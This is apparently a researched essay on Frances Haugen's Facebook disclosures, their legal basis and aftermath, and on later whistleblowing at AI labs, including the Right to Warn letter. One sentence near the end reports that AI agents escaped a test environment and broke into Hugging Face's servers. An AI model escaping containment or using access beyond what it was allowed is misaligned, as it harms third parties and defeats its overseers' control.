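# Frances Haugen and earlier tech whistleblowers as models for disclosures from AI labs

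## What Haugen disclosed about Facebook and what followed

Frances Haugen, an American product manager who worked at Facebook from June 2019 to May 2021, is one of the best-known whistleblowers in the technology industry. She gave tens of thousands of pages of the company's internal documents to Congress, the Wall Street Journal and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors. People who want staff at AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to be able to warn the public now often cite her case when they design laws, reporting routes and support services.

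A whistleblower can report internally (to a manager, a compliance office or the board), to a regulator or other public authority with power to investigate, or to the public, either directly or through journalists. Haugen went to regulators and the public at almost the same time. But much of her material came from Facebook researchers who had already reported problems internally by writing them up, posting them on the company's message board and presenting them to executives.

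### From the civic integrity team to the parliaments

Haugen had worked at Google, Yelp and Pinterest before Facebook. In her written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), she said she joined after someone close to her became radicalised online. She started as lead product manager for civic misinformation on the civic integrity team, which dealt with the abuse of Facebook around elections, and later moved to counter-espionage. Facebook dissolved the civic integrity team in December 2020, a few weeks after the US presidential election, a decision Haugen has described as a betrayal of democracy.

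Early that month she met Jeff Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter, on a hiking trail in Oakland, according to Deccan Herald. Over the following months she copied research reports, staff discussions and draft presentations for senior management. She later testified that many of the documents were on platforms open to every Facebook employee, according to the news story *Whistleblower to Senate*. In spring 2021 she approached Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit law office, and in May she left the company.

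The Journal began its series, the Facebook Files, in mid-September 2021 without naming her. She identified herself on the television programme 60 Minutes on 3 October and testified before a Senate subcommittee on 5 October. On 22 October a consortium of other news organisations started publishing its own stories, which became known as the Facebook Papers. She gave evidence to the UK Parliament on 25 October, to the European Parliament on 8 November and to a House subcommittee on 1 December. In *Written Testimony of Frances Haugen* (2021), prepared for the House, she added national security to the things she said Facebook's products weakened.

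Not all recipients got the same documents. The Journal worked from copies Haugen gave it directly. The SEC received documents supporting her complaints. Her lawyers gave Congress a redacted version, mainly with the names of users and junior employees removed, and the consortium worked from that version too. Her documents also went to the attorneys general of California, Massachusetts, Nebraska, Tennessee and Vermont. She did not give them to the Federal Trade Commission, the competition and consumer regulator, and one reason she gave was that Facebook's systems would stay dangerous even if the government broke up the company.

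### The research on Instagram and teenage girls

The article that people discussed longest appeared on 14 September. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) described Facebook's research on Instagram, which it owns. In 2019 and 2020, company researchers ran focus groups, online surveys and diary studies. In 2021, they surveyed tens of thousands of people and matched the answers with Facebook's records of how long each person had spent on Instagram and what they had seen there.

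The widely quoted figures came from the earlier work. "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls," the researchers had written on a slide in 2019. According to another slide, teenagers blamed Instagram "unprompted" for rising anxiety and depression. Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% in Britain and 6% in the United States traced them to Instagram.

Facebook responded publicly within two weeks. Its head of research, Pratiti Raychoudhury, argued in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (2021) that the Journal had misread exploratory work that measured perceptions and could not establish causes. Three days later the company released two of the slide decks with a critical note on nearly every slide.

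The notes show how the "one in three" figure arose. In the survey that Facebook researchers shared internally in November 2019, Instagram users in six countries each answered six randomly chosen yes-or-no questions about bad experiences in the past 30 days, on or off Instagram. Anyone who answered yes at least once was then asked follow-up questions about one of those experiences, including whether Instagram had made it better or worse or had no impact. A girl was therefore asked about Instagram's effect on her body image only if she drew that topic, reported a problem and got the follow-up questions about it. Fewer than 150 teenage girls were. A third of them is at most about fifty people, and Facebook had not adjusted the results to represent Instagram's users. Of the girls who answered, 22% said Instagram made their body-image problems better and 45.5% saw no impact.

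The suicide figures rest on even less evidence, from a survey that reached about 2,600 teenagers in the two countries. According to Facebook's notes, the chart left out everyone who had experienced a problem but traced none to Instagram, and this exclusion alone roughly doubled the percentages. Sixteen respondents said they had suicidal thoughts that began on Instagram. The remark about anxiety and depression came from focus groups with 40 teenagers, whom the researchers had recruited because they were already struggling. The discussion guide included a direct question about how social media could make someone's mental health worse, which is hard to reconcile with the description "unprompted".

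Facebook was mostly right about the statistics, but its reply had weaknesses. Raychoudhury complained that the Journal had not made clear that "one in three" covered only girls with body-image problems, yet she quoted the Journal's sentence, which describes the slide as summarising research on "teen girls who experience the issues". The article also reported, near its end, that Facebook's researchers considered some of the causality unclear and some of the samples small. Raychoudhury then cited the same survey as good news because, on 11 of 12 issues, girls who had the difficulty more often said that Instagram helped than that it hurt, but if the sample is too small to show harm, it can't show benefit either. Her reply also did not address the much larger surveys of 2021.

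The documents are far better evidence of what Facebook knew, and of how that compared with what it told people. In March 2021 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress that the research the company had seen suggested social apps can benefit mental health. In May Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, described the app's effect on teenagers' well-being as probably "quite small". When two senators asked for the internal research in August, Facebook sent a six-page letter that contained no studies. Wells and colleagues also described a pilot that hid "like" counts. It produced no measurable gain in well-being, but Facebook offered the option to all users after executives argued that parents and the press would take it as a sign that Instagram cared. None of this proves that Instagram makes girls ill, but the states later sued for deception, which does not require that proof.

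Facebook's sharpest attack on Haugen herself came after the Senate hearing, when its spokeswoman Lena Pietsch pointed out that Haugen had never worked on child safety. Haugen had said so repeatedly under questioning. Her lack of experience in that area weakens her own interpretation of the research, but it doesn't make the slides less credible, because other people wrote them.

### The ranking change, and why outsiders could not check

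A second group of documents concerned the News Feed, the stream of posts that Facebook selects for each user. In 2018 the company changed the ranking formula to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, and gave more weight to reshared posts. Separately, for about three years, the formula counted an emoji reaction, including anger, as much as five likes. Staff found that posts with many angry reactions were more likely to be toxic or false. They proposed fixes, but according to the documents, Zuckerberg resisted some of them because he feared that people would use Facebook less. The company eventually cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero.

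Haugen told the Senate that the result was a system that "amplifies division, extremism, and polarization". Zuckerberg answered in a Facebook post that it was "just not true" that the company put profit ahead of safety. Outsiders had no good way to settle the dispute because only Facebook could see what the formula showed to whom, and Haugen made this the centre of her case. She wrote that when tobacco companies advertised filtered cigarettes as safer, scientists could test the cigarettes. She compared Facebook's regulators to a transport department that has to regulate cars by watching them drive down the highway.

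Thomas Olesen, a researcher at Aarhus University, builds a theory on this difference in *Big Tech whistleblowing* (2026), an article in the journal Organization. He reads Haugen's autobiography alongside a sociological account of what whistleblowing does for democracy. He argues that Big Tech differs from Big Oil, Big Pharma and Big Tobacco because its technology is opaque and intangible, and because its pursuit of profit reaches deep into democracy and the channels people use to communicate. He derives a "paradox of visibility" from these differences. The public increasingly depends on insiders to learn how these systems work, but the same opacity, together with the companies' power and unclear legal definitions of wrongdoing, limits what an insider can achieve.

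The Instagram episode partly supports Olesen's argument. Andrew Przybylski, an Oxford researcher whose studies found little link between social media and depression, complained to the Journal that "we can't study the active ingredient". The leak gave outsiders slides describing the data but not the data itself, and five years later people can still argue over what the surveys measured. The contrast with tobacco is less sharp than his argument needs, since tobacco companies also hid their own research, but scientists could establish that smoking kills without seeing it. The legal point matters at least as much. No statute forbade a harmful ranking formula, so Haugen had to present much of what troubled her as Facebook misleading its investors.

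### What changed afterwards

The quickest result came on 27 September 2021, thirteen days after the Journal's article, when Instagram paused its plan for a version for children under 13. State attorneys general had objected to the plan months earlier, but Mosseri had told the Journal for that article that the product was "still in the works", so the timing strongly suggests that the disclosure finally prompted the pause. In 2024 the company, by then renamed Meta, introduced Teen Accounts, a set of protections for teenagers who use the ordinary app.

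In Europe, Haugen probably contributed most by strengthening the resolve of people who already wanted a strict law. The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, eleven months before she addressed the European Parliament. The proposal already required the largest platforms to assess the risks their systems create and to give vetted researchers access to data, which was close to what she wanted. She urged members to leave no loopholes and said the act could become a global gold standard. Lawmakers reached agreement in April 2022, and the act has applied in full since February 2024. Enforcement is slow. In October 2025, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta was not giving researchers adequate access to public data.

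Haugen's testimony was better timed in Britain, which had published its draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021. The committee that heard her was examining the draft to recommend changes. She was one of many witnesses, but the committee's report that December drew on her evidence in arguing that the law should address how platforms are designed as well as the individual posts on them. The bill became law in October 2023, and its child-safety duties took effect in July 2025.

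Haugen had asked most directly for legislation in the United States, but she got the least there. Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, the senators who led her hearing, wrote the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors. Haugen supported the bill, and the Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not pass it and it lapsed. Its sponsors reintroduced it in May 2025, and it was still not law at the end of that year. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would have given researchers the kind of access she called the starting point for regulation, lapsed at the end of 2024 without a floor vote in either chamber.

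The courts have done far more. On 18 November 2021 a bipartisan group of state attorneys general announced an investigation of Meta, and in 2023 dozens of states sued. The case went to trial in Oakland in August 2026, and Meta settled within about a week. The company agreed to pay $17 billion to resolve the claims of 47 states (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). It also agreed to set a hard cap on children's daily use, stop push notifications during school hours on weekdays and check users' ages. The payment equals roughly one month of Meta's 2025 revenue.

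Haugen's disclosure very plausibly triggered the states' investigation, although some attorneys general were already scrutinizing Instagram before September 2021. Ortutay wrote that the investigation followed newspaper reports, first by the Journal. Eight states led it, including all five whose attorneys general received Haugen's documents.

Haugen's papers seem to have mattered much less as evidence in court. In March 2026, the jury in New Mexico's own case against Meta imposed a $375 million penalty (Fortune, 2026). The jurors found that Meta had misled consumers about risks to children, and the company promised to appeal, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. Haugen did not testify, but jurors asked whether they would see what she had leaked, Hughes (2026) reported in *Haugen's Meta leak palpable in New Mexico trial, despite her not testifying*.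 They did see video depositions of Meta executives not previously shown in public, which Lee (2026) described in *Mark Zuckerberg, Adam Mosseri's words used against them in never-before-seen videos*.

The pattern was similar in California. In Los Angeles a jury awarded $6 million on 25 March 2026 to a woman who had used social media compulsively as a child. The defendants, Meta and Google, both said they would appeal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The plaintiff's lawyers had obtained company records through discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence, and the judge had allowed some of them to be made public before the trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial*. In Oakland the states relied on a second whistleblower, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who had worked on safety at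 Meta. Béjar testified that Zuckerberg's 2021 denial that Meta put profit first was "not an accurate statement", according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026).

The states also showed the Oakland jury documents from 2023, two years after Haugen had left. MLex (2026), a legal news service, described a staff chat from July of that year about slides for Mosseri. Company lawyers were removing figures from the slides, including one showing that teenagers saw eating-disorder content at 2.5 times the adult rate. Meta had withheld parts of the chat as privileged legal advice until the judge, who could compel disclosure as no leaker could, overruled it during the trial.

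The same chat suggests that Haugen's disclosures made some Meta employees more guarded about research. One employee said the lawyers' edits were meant "to avoid more facebook files". Another guessed that the lawyers did not want a paper trail leading to executives who might have to testify. Francesco Fogu, the design director who took part in the chat, told the court that the team had moved the data to later in the deck, and that the meeting with Mosseri led to Teen Accounts. In a separate trial in Tennessee, a senior Meta data analyst told jurors that the company should not publish its user research, because he had learned from a "famous leak" how people would misrepresent it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*.

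## How Haugen was protected, and what other tech whistleblowers lacked

Haugen had a legal plan before the public knew her name, largely thanks to John Tye, the founder of Whistleblower Aid, who had reported National Security Agency surveillance in 2014 while working at the State Department. In The Markup's *The Making of a Modern Whistleblower* (2021), an interview from the week of her Senate testimony, Tye recalled that a mutual colleague had suggested she call. He first advised her to file complaints with the SEC. Haugen hesitated because she did not want to treat Facebook as an adversary. Tye told her that filing would trigger protection from retaliation (punishment for reporting, such as dismissal, demotion or a lawsuit), and that the SEC was one of the agencies most likely to act on her evidence.

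### Social harms as false statements to investors

The SEC can punish a company for misleading investors, but not for harming teenagers or spreading hatred. So in every complaint, Haugen's lawyers compared Facebook's public statements with its internal documents and argued that investors would have cared about the difference. CBS News published the filings in *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* and counted at least eight. They covered teenagers' mental health, hate speech, the 2020 election and the Capitol attack, human trafficking, ethnic violence abroad, the ranking formula, lenient treatment of prominent users, and the size of the audience that Facebook sold to advertisers.

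The hate speech complaint shows both the strength and the weakness of the method. Facebook publicly boasted that it proactively removed more than 90% of the hate speech it identified. But according to one internal document, it deleted less than 5% of all hate speech, and even that was "an optimistic estimate".

Both figures can be true. Suppose users post 1,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 40, 38 of which it found before anyone complained. It can then report that it caught 95% of what it removed, although 96% of the hateful messages are still up. Just Security, a law and policy journal that summarised all eight complaints, warned that the two sets of figures were hard to compare for this reason. The complaint therefore depends on showing that the public figure was a half-truth. US securities law covers half-truths, but they are harder to prove than outright lies.

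The lawyers also had to show that the gap was material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. Sherry (2021), in *Facebook whistleblower asserts company concealed the extent of harm it causes*, identified two arguments in the complaints. The first was that people would use Facebook less if the truth came out, which would reduce advertising revenue. The second was that some investors would not want to own a company that did such harm, an argument that could turn almost any corporate misconduct into securities fraud. The hate speech complaint was stronger because Facebook had used the disputed figure, its rate of proactive detection, to persuade its own investors. In 2021, some shareholders proposed a review of how Facebook handled false and divisive content, and the company cited that rate when it called the review unnecessary.

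One complaint, which alleged that Facebook overcharged advertisers by counting people with several accounts more than once, needed no such stretching. According to the Whistleblowers Blog, Whistleblower Aid filed two more complaints in February 2022, about misinformation on climate change and covid.

The SEC must review such complaints, but it decides whether to investigate and how long to take, and it can pass the material to the Justice Department or state attorneys general. When 60 Minutes asked about Haugen's filings in October 2021, the agency would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If a whistleblower's original information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that created the programme, entitles that person to between 10% and 30% of the money collected. By 2020 the SEC had awarded whistleblowers about $500 million, according to Just Security.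 The protection from retaliation applies whether or not enforcement succeeds.

### What the law protects, and where it stops

Haugen's lawyers relied on two statutes and a rule. One of the statutes, Dodd-Frank, lets a whistleblower who suffers retaliation sue in federal court and recover double back pay. But the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC. Someone who complains to a manager and loses their job before contacting the agency cannot sue under it, which is why Tye wanted the filings made early.

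The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects reports to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress, but it mainly covers staff of listed companies and their contractors. A whistleblower must first complain to the Labor Department, normally within 180 days, and can recover ordinary back pay.

SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from telling the SEC about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC first used the rule against an employer in 2015, when the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 over a form under which staff could be disciplined for discussing internal investigations without permission. The SEC did not have to show that the form had stopped anyone from reporting to the agency.

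Tye told The Markup that no employer could stop Haugen from communicating with the SEC or Congress, and that Facebook's own confidentiality agreement said so. He attributed both rights to Dodd-Frank, which is a little too simple, because Rule 21F-17, which implements that law, mentions only the SEC. The protection for going to Congress comes mainly from Sarbanes-Oxley, which penalises retaliation but does not cancel a contract.

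It was also unclear whether Dodd-Frank still protected Haugen, because it forbids discrimination "in the terms and conditions of employment" and she had left Facebook before the complaints were filed. The Markup's editor, Julia Angwin, raised this in the interview. Tye expected courts to rule that Haugen was covered, by analogy with civil rights law and with the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud against the government.

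Appeals courts have split on the second analogy. In *Felten v. William Beaumont Hospital* (2021), the Sixth Circuit let a former employee sue under the False Claims Act over alleged blacklisting after his dismissal. In *Potts v. Center for Excellence in Higher Education* (2018), the Tenth Circuit held that the act covers only retaliation during employment. The college in *Potts* had sued a former director for breaking a promise not to disparage it after she complained to its accreditor, which closely resembles what Haugen's lawyers feared. Neither ruling binds courts in California, where Facebook is based. Haugen's position under Sarbanes-Oxley was better because the Labor Department's regulations count former employees as employees.

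Haugen's disclosure to the Wall Street Journal did the most to make her case famous, but it had the weakest legal protection, and the law on it was the clearest. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), Boeing had fired two auditors after they told a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the company's financial controls. The auditors argued that a press report could bring the problem to the attention of Congress or a regulator. The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in California, rejected this argument because Sarbanes-Oxley lists who may receive a protected report, and journalists are not on the list. Filing documents with the SEC does not extend the protection to copies sent to a reporter.

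Tye told 60 Minutes that Dodd-Frank protected Haugen from lawsuits, but he sounded less confident when he told Angwin that even a frivolous suit could be devastating for Haugen. Facebook had taken no legal action by then, and no lawsuit against Haugen has come to light since, so no court has tested the strategy. Apart from Dodd-Frank, Facebook had a good reason not to sue, because suing a witness whom senators of both parties had just praised would have looked terrible.

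### Who paid

Good legal arguments are of limited use to someone who can't afford to make them. Tye had spent about $13,000 on lawyers for his own disclosure in 2014, and he co-founded Whistleblower Aid in 2017 to represent people without charge. Haugen's case cost far more. By 9 October 2021, six days after she identified herself, the organisation had paid out well over a quarter of a million dollars. The money went on:

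- legal fees
- security
- media coaching and other consultants
- travel and logistics
- computer hardware
- a team to redact the documents before they went to Congress

Tye put spending before the case became public at hundreds of thousands of dollars, but gave no breakdown. Whistleblower Aid could not ask donors to support a secret case, so it started an online fundraiser only after the case was public, when most of the work was done. Any case that has to be kept secret will have this funding problem, and the organisation is still small. In 2024 it took in about $1.4 million and spent about $2.1 million. A handful of cases on Haugen's scale would use up much of its budget.

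After Haugen went public, Luminate, a philanthropic organisation backed by the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, paid her expenses on a three-week tour of Europe and helped arrange meetings with senior officials, according to TIME's *Inside Frances Haugen’s Decision to Take on Facebook*. Bill Burton, a former Obama White House spokesman, reportedly helped with the press. Haugen also had savings, and said she had bought into cryptocurrency "at the right time". She could afford to lose her salary, unlike many engineers with a mortgage and unvested shares.

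Her critics concluded that this was an organised campaign backed by a billionaire, and that she was not fully independent. Luminate replied that it began working with her only after she had gone public. That answers the suggestion that it recruited her, but omits that Omidyar's philanthropy was already helping to fund Whistleblower Aid (his Omidyar Network gave it $150,000 in 2020). *The Facebook whistleblower*, a blog post from Maastricht University's law faculty, accepted that the campaign was organised and well funded but described this as an advantage, because it kept attention on the disclosures and made it harder to turn the story against her personally.

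The money is a reason to be careful with Haugen's policy advice, particularly on the European tour, where a group that lobbies for regulation was paying, but it gives little reason to doubt documents that other people wrote. How she chose the documents matters more. She told TIME that she traced the careers of safety-team colleagues she admired, many of whom had left in frustration, and gathered their slides, research and proposals. A collection made that way will over-represent people who lost internal arguments.

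### Shultz, Zhang and Gebru

Tyler Shultz had a strong case and a regulator to take it to, but he had to pay for his own defence. He worked at Theranos, a private company that claimed to run many tests on a few drops of blood. His grandfather George Shultz, a former secretary of state, sat on its board. In 2014 he wrote to New York State's health department under a false name about how Theranos handled its quality tests. He also took his concerns to its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, and resigned after her deputy sent him a scathing reply. He later became a source for the Wall Street Journal reporter John Carreyrou. Theranos's lawyers pressed him to sign statements about his contacts with the press, and he refused. His family spent more than $400,000 on legal fees.

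The Theranos case shows how a regulator with the right powers can strengthen a whistleblower's disclosure. After Shultz's former colleague Erika Cheung wrote to the federal agency in charge in 2015, health inspectors checked whether a Theranos laboratory followed the rules and found serious failures. They had the authority to enter the laboratory, while no inspector had comparable authority over Facebook's News Feed.

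Sophie Zhang's case was the closest precedent for Haugen's. As a data scientist at Facebook, Zhang found governments and political parties in countries including Honduras and Azerbaijan using fake accounts and pages to inflate their support or harass opponents. Facebook fired her in September 2020. She turned down $64,000 in severance because it came with a non-disparagement agreement, and on her last day she posted a 7,800-word memo on the internal message board. Facebook took it down, then got her web host to take down a password-protected copy on her own site.

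The Guardian published Zhang's account in April 2021, but the British Parliament did not hear her until 18 October, two weeks after Haugen appeared on television. Haugen's campaign helped create an audience for Zhang, but their subjects also differed, and Washington was always going to care less about fake likes in Honduras than about Facebook's effects on American teenagers. Haugen also used Zhang's work. One of her SEC complaints cited a former Facebook data scientist's findings about Honduras and Azerbaijan, and the phrases it quoted match Zhang's memo.

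Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, had no secret documents and no obvious law to invoke. In late 2020 Google told her to withdraw a research paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She set conditions for staying, and Google ended her employment at once. Gebru said she was fired, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. What protection she had came from colleagues and other researchers. About 7,000 people signed an open letter, members of Congress sent questions, and Google reorganised its AI ethics work. None of this got her job back, but the paper came out a few months later, and anyone could judge its arguments without access to Google's files.

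### An SEC complaint did not protect Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams did some of what Tye had advised and was still ordered not to speak. Facebook dismissed her as director of global public policy in 2017, and she then signed a severance agreement with non-disparagement and private arbitration clauses. She complained to the SEC in April 2024. In her memoir, *Careless People*, published in March 2025, she accused executives of sexual harassment and other misconduct. Meta said that the accusations were false and that it had fired her for poor performance and toxic behaviour.

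Meta asked for emergency arbitration four days before publication, and the arbitrator ruled the day after the book came out, without hearing from her. According to The Washington Times (2025), the order barred her from disparaging Meta whether or not she believed what she was saying, and from promoting the book. It did not bind her publisher, and the book became a bestseller.

In a June 2026 court filing, *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Wynn-Williams (2026) says that Meta sent notice of the hearing to an address it knew she no longer used, and that it is seeking $50,000 for each breach of the severance agreement. At the Hay Festival in Wales that spring, she sat silently through her own panel discussion, and Meta asked for further penalties over her appearance.

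The SEC complaint did not prevent any of this because Rule 21F-17 protects communications with the SEC, and Meta was enforcing a promise about what she told everyone else. By her account, when the arbitrator refused to lift the order, he suggested that she could not talk informally with legislators in the United States or Europe, since they might repeat her allegations in public. That is the more worrying part for anyone who wants to disclose to Congress. Nine days after his refusal, she testified to a Senate subcommittee anyway.

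She sued Meta in federal court in California on 25 June 2026, arguing that the order is invalid (Ortutay, 2026). Meta says she agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted $780,000, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*. Meta's argument has some force, because she took a large sum in return for a promise. But the case also shows how cheaply a company can buy silence on matters of public interest if it does so before the employee has decided to speak. Zhang refused her severance and kept her freedom to criticise the company. Haugen resigned, and the only contract Tye described was a confidentiality agreement with an exception for official reports.

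### The AI Whistleblower Initiative's cases

Stories like these are easy to pick to suit an argument, so a larger collection would be useful. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, or AIWI, a group that supports insiders at AI companies, has published six cases of named whistleblowers. Besides Haugen and Gebru, they are:

- Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement
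- Jack Poulson, who resigned from Google over a censored search engine for China
- Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla
- Shane Jones, who warned US authorities about violent and sexualised pictures from a Microsoft image generator

AIWI reports that every case had an impact on the company, but this is weak evidence about an insider's chances of having one. The group started with more than 70 known cases and selected those about AI safety risks or leading AI companies. People whom everyone ignored seldom become known cases, and AIWI counts increased public scrutiny as an impact. It used public information and invited the whistleblowers to review the texts, but it did not contact the companies. It also credits Haugen with directly shaping the EU's Digital Services Act, which the Commission had proposed before she left Facebook.

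The personal outcomes are more informative because they vary so much, even among the successes. Three of the six founded organisations, according to AIWI, and Jones still works at Microsoft. Krupski won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but remains unemployed. Only half are known to have had legal support, though AIWI thinks the true number is probably higher.

AIWI also lists 16 cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which insiders spoke to journalists anonymously, six of them at OpenAI and five at xAI. Haugen also wanted to stay anonymous at first, until Tye pointed out that she could not then speak publicly about policy. Staying anonymous costs much less than a campaign like hers, but it is getting harder. In one of the 16 cases, OpenAI's security team reportedly gave a custom version of ChatGPT access to staff messages, emails and documents, and used it to compare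 news stories with internal records and work out who could have leaked the information.

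## How AI lab staff and advocates have used the Haugen example

Two lawyers are the most direct links between Haugen's case and the AI labs. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented former OpenAI employees in 2024 when they campaigned for the freedom to warn the public. Gazetteer SF reported that he had also represented Haugen, while the New York Times said only that he had advised her. Mary Inman, who represented both Haugen and Tyler Shultz, helped found Psst, a nonprofit that assists tech workers who have something to report. The lawyers' involvement does not show that the lab employees set out to copy Haugen.

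Haugen has made the comparison herself. She used the publicity for *The Social Reckoning*, Aaron Sorkin's October 2026 film about her disclosure, to address AI lab staff. She told Nolan (2026), in *The Facebook whistleblower behind 'The Social Reckoning'*, that she hoped they would recognise themselves in her character: "If they see something, feel like they can say something." She told Cadwalladr (2026), in *‘We have a $1tn company acting desperate’*, that keeping a secret has consequences, and that people are human beings first, citizens second and employees third. On the radio that week, she said that helping whistleblowers is the best hope of reining in AI (KUAR, 2026, *Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen says helping whistleblowers is the best hope*).

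Haugen doesn't want a pause in AI development, because she thinks whoever refuses to slow down would win. She wants the law to require independent audits of AI companies, as it does for banks. She told Nolan that AI companies publish far more research than Facebook ever did, but she doubts that it reflects what is happening inside them. Her SEC complaints were based on the same kind of gap at Facebook, but she had documents for those and only a suspicion about the labs. Her comments about children are closer to the evidence she had from Facebook. In June 2026 she predicted that the next big legal battle would be over the AI friends that minors talk to (Pascual, 2026, *Frances Haugen*).

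### The Right to Warn letter

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI for two years and resigned in April 2024 because he thought the company was putting speed ahead of safety. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an exit agreement with a non-disparagement clause, and anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and on 11 May he wrote on LessWrong, an online forum, that his equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets later valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*.

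The exit agreement also barred signers from mentioning that it existed, so the public could learn about it only from someone who hadn't signed. Vox published an investigation on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and Kokotajlo seems to have kept his. OpenAI then dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and promised to release most former staff from it. Altman said he had not known the company could take equity back. Vox then reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved those terms.

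Lessig approached Kokotajlo after the Vox story and worked for the group without charge. On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. They described risks ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction and asked AI companies to make four commitments:

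- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity
- to create an anonymous way of raising risks with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to support a culture of open criticism, provided that staff protect trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

OpenAI agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to its anonymous integrity hotline and a new safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The hotline met part of the second demand, but a company hotline does not connect anyone with a regulator. Google did not respond to press requests.

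The fourth demand was the most contentious. Joshua Achiam, a safety researcher at OpenAI, objected that it would leave safety staff free to disclose a frontier lab's confidential information on their own judgement, and that such disclosures can be dangerous however good the motive. His objection is serious because leaked details of how to train a powerful model, or how to get around its safeguards, could help people who want to misuse it, whereas a leaked slide about body image embarrasses a company.

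The signatories had already partly answered Achiam. They accepted that staff should not release confidential information unnecessarily, and should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. Until then, they wanted to keep the freedom to go public. That is much narrower than a general licence to leak, but they did not say who decides whether a process is adequate. In practice the employee would decide, so their position only partly resolves Achiam's worry.

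In April 2025 Lessig asked a federal judge to let twelve former OpenAI employees file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, according to Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*. They accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Whistleblowers had followed Haugen's route more closely in July 2024, when they filed a complaint with the SEC about OpenAI's agreements.

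### General warnings and documents

The journalist Casey Newton grouped the letter's signatories with Haugen and Timnit Gebru in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024). In his account, tech companies hire idealistic people to build safeguards, executives lose interest and cut the team, and some of its members speak out. But he thought the letter lacked specifics. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this but later acknowledged a test in India.

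Newton allowed that confidentiality agreements might explain why the Right to Warn letter lacked detail, but the lack of detail is still its biggest difference from Haugen's disclosures. Readers could ignore Haugen's opinions and look at what Facebook's researchers had written, and Facebook could dispute individual slides. The letter's signatories asked people to trust their judgement about dangers that mostly lay in the future. Newton expected readers to interpret the letter according to what they already believed about AI risk.

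The dispute over the exit agreements is a better parallel to the Facebook Files than the June letter. Vox had the contracts and could compare them with Altman's public statements, and OpenAI backed down within days. The letter got a polite statement, despite endorsements from Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in the field. The responses differed partly because a contract clause is easy to drop, while the letter asked for a lasting change in how labs treat dissent. It is hard to tell how thoroughly OpenAI kept its promise about the clause. Over 500 people may have signed the agreements, by one estimate on LessWrong, but only five signers have said publicly that the company released them.

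A general warning can still reach far more people than most leaks do. Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. On 8 September 2026 he said he was leaving Anthropic, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. His resignation letter had more than 100 million views within days, and three senators who disagreed about AI backed the same bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Julie Menin, the speaker of New York's city council, had urged AI whistleblowers to testify and invited him to a hearing on 5 October.

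Coxon released no cache of documents either, so the reception probably had more to do with timing. By the time of his announcement, the public had other evidence that something was wrong and needed less of it from him. In 2024 Newton could write that the harms from language models had been more funny than terrifying. But in July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. Two days before Coxon's announcement, OpenAI's chief scientist called racing ahead at all costs absurd.

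### Advice, a digital safe and legal grants

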